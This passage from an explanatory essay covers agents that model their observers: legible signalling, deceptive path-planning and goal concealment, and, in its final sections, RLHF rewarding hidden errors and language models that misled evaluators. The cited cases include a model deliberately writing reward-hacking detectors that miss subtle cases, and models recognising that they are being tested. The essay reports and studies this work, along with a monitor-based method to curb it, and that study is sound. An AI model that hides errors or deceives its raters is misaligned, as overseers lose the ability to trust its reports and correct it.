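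These agents predict each other's next move and don't infer hidden goals, so their levels don't correspond exactly to literal and pragmatic observers. Mismatches are also unusually harmful in the simple game, because the agents have to break a tie. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, mismatched pairs averaged between 35 and 66 points, and some scored higher than matched pairs.

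### What a designer can do

An agent that is unsure what its observer is like can assign a probability to each possibility and average over them. If a wrong guess wastes 6 steps, the leader should veer left only if the probability that the follower considers C is below about 0.39. If the follower's β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, the detour is worthwhile when a wrong guess wastes more than about 4 steps. This threshold lies between the thresholds for the two values separately, which are 2.6 and 8. Averaging makes planning harder because the agent has to track a separate belief for each kind of observer, and it works only if the observer's actual kind is among those the agent considers.

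Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on exaggeration is a simpler precaution and doesn't require a list of observers. But it wouldn't prevent the mistake over C, because even a modest veer can cause it.

A designer can also learn the observer model from data. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes this for robot arms because earlier methods for legible motion relied on hand-written observer models. A learned model can capture expectations the designer didn't think of, but a single model of the average person would still misjudge individuals, as the pragmatic robot did.

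#### Watching how the observer reacts

If the observer responds during the task, the agent can use the response to correct its model. Suppose the leader veers left when it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the follower considering C. That probability rises to 1 if the follower then heads for C, and falls to 0.23 if it heads for A.

*Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a simulated teacher that watches a learner, infers what it knows, and chooses the demonstration that helps it most for the effort involved. Learners did better with this teacher than with one that ignored their differences, and the advantage grew as the teacher saw more of their behaviour.

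Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent tracks how well each level predicts its partner's moves. One version always uses the level with the fewest mistakes. It scored 70 to 75 points in the simple game with fixed-level partners. But when two of these agents played each other, they scored 0, because each kept adjusting to a partner that was adjusting in the same way. Another version picks a level at random, favouring those with fewer mistakes. It scored slightly less with most fixed-level partners, but two of them together averaged 68 points, because the randomness let them stop adjusting in the same way.

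An agent may also misread its observer's reactions. Hilpert and colleagues note that people's feedback to learning robots is often late, inconsistent or based on a misunderstanding of what the robot is doing. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents built on language models may model their peers differently from one interaction to the next, because the language model processes their memories again each time. An estimate of how such a partner reasons could therefore soon be out of date. If the observer is passive, the agent has no reactions to learn from.

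#### Reading people literally by default

The literal assumption is the safer default for a robot that learns from people. It avoids the worst pairing in Milli and Dragan's proof, did at least as well in their test, and takes less computation.

The literal assumption does give up something when the partner is known to teach, as in Fisac and colleagues' soup example. Pragmatic reading is therefore easier to justify when one designer controls both robots than when a robot works with a stranger. Milli and Dragan instead suggest building robots that are easier for humans to teach, and they think simpler robots may be better for this.

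#### Saying it in words

Where the agent can send a message, it depends less on how the observer interprets movement. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, the message "A" carries a penalty of 0.25 and the follower considers it four times as likely when the target is A as when it is anything else. A leader that sends it and goes straight has an average total of 5.45 with a follower that considers only A and B. This holds whether the follower's β is 1 or 0.25 and whether or not the follower sees the first move. With a follower that also considers C, the total is 5.78, compared with 9.44 for the veer.

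A message can also correct the observer's model. Persiani and Hellström point out that an agent generally can't know what model its observer uses. If the agent's mirror model doesn't match the observer's, the agent may calculate that its behaviour is clear when the observer finds it baffling. An explanation based only on the agent's model may then fail as well. They describe an alternative called model reconciliation, in which the agent tells the observer what to change in the observer's model of it. The robot with the protruding arm, for example, could mention the arm instead of taking the risky path that people expect.

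The observer can also help. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) argues that unhelpful feedback from a learner can leave teacher and learner with false beliefs about each other. It proposes that a robot learner estimate what its teacher wrongly believes about it and choose feedback that corrects this.

A message still depends on an assumption about how much the observer trusts it. If the follower thinks the leader would send "A" equally often for every target, the message doesn't change the follower's beliefs about the target, and the leader incurs the 0.25 penalty for no benefit.

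## Hiding and misleading with the same methods

An agent that can predict what an observer will conclude can use that prediction to hide its goal. In an observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), the designer only has to change the belief reward so that the agent gets more reward when the observer is unsure or wrong. Strouse and colleagues did something similar by giving their information bonus a negative weight.

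An agent can deceive an observer about its goal in two ways, which researchers name with terms from the military strategists Bell and Whaley. Simulation raises the observer's belief in a false goal. Dissimulation keeps the observer's belief spread over several goals, so that the observer has no good reason to pick the true one.

Suppose an opponent watches the leader in the two-robot example and tries to reach its target first. If the target is A, going straight is dissimulation, because it leaves the opponent's belief in A at 0.50. It is also the shortest route, so hiding the target takes no extra steps. Veering right is simulation. It lowers the belief in A to 0.12 but lengthens the route from 4 steps to 7. If the opponent guesses in proportion to its belief, this bluff is worthwhile only when a wrong guess is worth more than about 7.9 steps to the leader. The threshold for the honest signal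 to a teammate was 2.6 steps, because that signal added one step instead of three.

As with rewards for legibility, the designer has to keep the task reward strong enough. Otherwise the leader earns the most reward by staying at the start forever, since this reveals nothing to an observer.

A bluff is also less effective against an observer who expects it. If the opponent thinks that a quarter of leaders bluff, a right veer lowers its belief in A only to 0.31, and the bluff must gain about 15.8 steps to be worthwhile. If it thinks that half of them bluff, it learns nothing from the veer, and the leader has wasted three steps. Going straight still works because a leader does that for either target, so even an opponent who knows the leader's policy learns nothing from it. But the leader eventually has to turn towards A, so it can't stay ambiguous for the whole trip.

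### Deceptive paths

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) studies how long an agent can keep an observer from identifying its goal. It calls a step truthful if the observer gives the real goal a higher probability than any other, and deceptive if not. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which all steps are truthful. The paper judges a path by how close this point is to the goal. Counting deceptive steps would be misleading, because an agent could circle a false goal many times and still reveal its real goal long before reaching it.

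Their observer uses a rule much like the cost-ratio rule for robot motion, so its belief depends only on where the agent is now. Around each goal there is therefore a region in which that goal is the most probable, whatever route the agent took. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. No step can be deceptive within this distance of the real goal:

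(c + a − b) / 2

If the real goal A and the decoy B are 6 steps apart and both are 4 steps from the start, the leader can deceive the observer until the leader is 3 steps from A. A decoy that lies beyond the real goal works better. If A is 4 steps from the start and B is another 4 steps further in the same direction, the formula gives 0, and the observer can't tell which goal is real until the leader stops.

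Masters and Sardina tested four strategies on 50 problems based on video game maps, each with three added false goals. The percentages show how many paths were deceptive at two points on the way to the region around the real goal.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, no deception | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Go to a decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
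| Head for the best last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every truthful step | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

The last strategy deceived the observer as fully as a trip to the decoy, with paths only 15% longer than the shortest.

However, the observer in this test was a program that used the same rule as the planner and did not account for deception. It would still be deceived after the agent reached the decoy and left, whereas Masters and Sardina point out that a person would immediately see that the decoy wasn't the goal. They consider it reasonable to assume a naive observer in a first encounter.

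### Hiding a reward function

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies dissimulation to an agent with learned action values. The observer has a list of reward functions the agent might be pursuing, and the agent has action values for each.

In the paper's ambiguity model, the agent considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about its goal. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, so it would pick the action that leaves the observer least uncertain.) The agent therefore stops imitating a decoy once moving towards its real goal means moving away from that decoy. Without this restriction, it zigzagged between goals to keep them all plausible. The paper's irrationality model instead rewards behaviour that fits none of the candidate goals well.

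The first test used an automated observer that didn't expect deception. For each path, the researchers averaged the observer's belief in the most likely false goal minus its belief in the real one. The average was −0.24 for an honest agent and −0.16 for the ambiguity model. For the irrationality model, it was −0.13 with a lower weight on irrationality and −0.009 with a higher one. On average, then, even the most deceptive agent only made the observer believe in a false goal about as much as in the real one, and in some cases its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

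The second test was harder for the agent because its observers were 69 people who knew that it might be hiding its destination. They estimated the probability of each destination after seeing 25%, 50% or 75% of a path. The deceptive agents still misled them after 75% of a path, and more so with five possible destinations than with three. But with three destinations, people who saw 75% of an ambiguous path did slightly better than those who saw 75% of an honest one. The difference was under three percentage points, and Liu and colleagues attributed it to noise.

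The warning seems to have made people suspicious of honest agents too. Early in an honest path, they rated a false destination above the real one on average. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error came from the warning and how much from the difficulty of judging paths by eye.

The ambiguity model needs accurate action values in places that an honest agent has no reason to visit. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found that the model is ineffective when the agent has to learn these values by trial and error, because training explores the wrong places. They had the agent follow the deceptive policy during training instead, which worked about as well as the original method does with a full model of the environment.

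Concealment can also interfere with a learner that tries to infer a reward from observed behavior. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) reports that inverse reinforcement learning has limitations when demonstrations are deceptive.

### Friends and opponents watching together

An agent may have to inform a teammate and mislead an opponent. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) first treated the two tasks separately within one framework. The observer receives a signal for each action, but different actions can produce the same signal. A plan hides the goal if its signals fit at least k candidate goals, and it is legible if they fit at most j. The same search program finds both kinds of plan, but it uses a different stopping test and scores partial plans differently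 for each.

They demonstrated this with a robot that adds sugar to a cup while a person tries to tell whether it is sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot asks the person to stir and picks up an unlabelled container of sugar while they are distracted. To reveal it, the robot asks the person to pass the labelled sugar, which makes sure they are paying attention.

In tests on three planning domains, plans that hid the goal were longer on average than legible ones. In one example, the robot finishes its stack of blocks in six actions and then moves other blocks around for another six. The method assumes that the opponent doesn't know how the planner works, because an opponent who knew this could run the planner for each goal and compare the results. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to the planner to prevent this.

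*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) puts an ally and an opponent in the same scene. The agent can inform the ally while keeping the opponent uncertain only if the two perceive different things. In the paper's example, factories A and B each hold two packages, and a truck delivers two of the four. The ally has a barcode database that shows which factory each package came from, while the opponent can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs fit what the ally sees. If it takes both from A, the ally knows which packages they are, but the opponent still has six possible pairs. An agreed code could give the ally the same advantage, like the private conventions of Hanabi teams.

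A plan's score is the number of goals that remain possible for the opponent minus the number that remain possible for the ally, divided by the largest possible difference. Loading both packages from A scores 1, and loading one from each factory scores 0.4. In the three most complex test domains, the average scores were only 0.24 to 0.36. With five candidate goals, that leaves the opponent with about one more possible goal than the ally. These scores were still better than those of methods that only hid the goal or only revealed it.

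The method can guarantee that at least k goals remain possible from the opponent's point of view, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the opponent can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k. But this assumes that all the remaining goals are equally likely. An opponent that uses inverse planning might do better by noticing that the plan would be wasteful for some of them.

#### Different views of the same path

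*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, published in February 2026, covers observers who see different parts of a robot's path. Each observer has a fixed field of view and a weight between −1 and 1, which is positive for friends and negative for opponents. The planner starts with a straight line to the goal and repeatedly tries random variations. It rewards paths that are legible within friends' fields of view. For opponents, it either makes the path suggest a decoy goal or tries to keep the path out of their field of view. The table shows how legible the true goal is to each observer in three simulated scenes.

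| Scene | Path | Legibility to the friend | Legibility to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoid the opponent's view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Opponent sees everything the friend sees, friend has more weight | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Friend sees everything the opponent sees, opponent has more weight | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
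| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the views partly overlapped, the robot could inform the friend while outside the opponent's view. When one view lay entirely inside the other, its movements became less legible to both observers. In the second scene, the straight line scored higher than the decoy path on the paper's own weighted objective, 0.57 to 0.54. The score of 0 for avoidance is too favourable, because an opponent who sees nothing can still guess.

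No people took part in these tests, and the planner knew exactly what each observer could see. The paper also warns that an opponent who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it.

### The case for concealment

Most of this research presents concealment as protection. Masters and Sardina use the example of a convoy carrying a VIP while an assassin's controller tries to work out its destination. Kulkarni and colleagues mention attackers who can infer a password from the timing of keystrokes. In such cases, an agent that made its behaviour clear to everyone would help the attacker. Some roboticists also argue that deception can benefit the person deceived.

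Sreedharan and colleagues, who discuss these methods, warn that an agent able to manipulate people's mental models could lie to them, and that people may not realise that an apparently simple tool is modelling them. They compare this to targeted advertising on social media, where they think users would be more guarded if they knew how closely the platforms profile them. People accept white lies from each other, but Sreedharan and colleagues are unsure whether anyone wants them from machines. They conclude that AI systems should understand people's mental models without exploiting them with intent to harm.

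This standard rules out fraud but doesn't settle harder cases. The cooking robot that distracts someone to protect a secret recipe may do no harm, yet the person hasn't agreed to be distracted. Dissimulation is easier to defend than simulation, because keeping a password private doesn't require anyone to believe something false. Either is hardest to defend when the observer is responsible for checking the agent's work.

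### When training pays for a good impression

The agents described so far hide things because their designers intended them to, but training can also produce concealment that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's behaviour, and training changes the system to earn higher ratings. If the raters see only part of what happened, training rewards the system for what they believe happened, whether or not it is true. The rating then works like a belief reward with no separate task reward to limit its effect.

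*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) defines two failures that can result. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance to convince the raters that it did well. In one example, an agent that installs software can hide its error messages from a person who reads only the log.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows both failures. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 4 to the user. A failure is worth −2 if the user can read the error message and −3 if not. The ordinary log shows errors but stays empty after a success. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 0.1 probability that it hides a failure, and so gives a rating of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3. The agent can also keep a detailed log that proves what happened, but this wastes time worth 0.2.

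| What the agent does | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ordinary log | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Hides error messages | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Keeps a detailed log | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors, which is the worst option for the user. If the agent cannot hide errors but the rater still suspects it of doing so, training favours overjustification, where the agent produces the detailed log even though the user would be better off with the ordinary one.

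Making raters more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because no level of suspicion makes the ordinary log the best-rated choice. Once raters put the probability that an empty log hides a failure above about 0.46, hiding errors earns a lower rating than keeping a detailed log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) links both failures to training in which the program that learns to predict ratings is usually given data on everything the agent did, although the raters saw only part of it. The paper suggests that in some cases the program should be given only what the raters saw. *RLHS* (2025) deals with a different problem, in which raters misjudge how the system's behaviour will affect them later.

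#### Evidence from language models

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases in which language models misled the people assessing them. In one from 2025, a model was supposed to write instructions for detecting reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). Its instructions looked credible, but the model had deliberately designed them to miss subtle cases. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes such behaviour hard to measure.

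To discourage deception, Li and colleagues train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of the agent's actions and report any deception it finds. A third model, the checker, compares each report with the record. If the report is correct, the monitor earns a reward and the agent incurs a penalty. The monitor keeps learning during training, so it can adapt when the agent finds new ways to deceive. Li and colleagues prove that the agent will stop deceiving if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from the raters' limited view, and if the checker's errors are small enough that accurate reports still earn more than false ones.

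In the installation example, hiding errors stops being the best choice once the penalty for each exposed failure is above 5, and the agent switches to the detailed log. That log is unnecessary but not deceptive, so the monitor doesn't report it and the overjustification remains.

Li and colleagues tested the method on role-playing, question answering with a search tool, and online shopping. It reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher in the search task and 39.8% higher in the shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. The agents were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would still work with an agent much more capable than its monitor.
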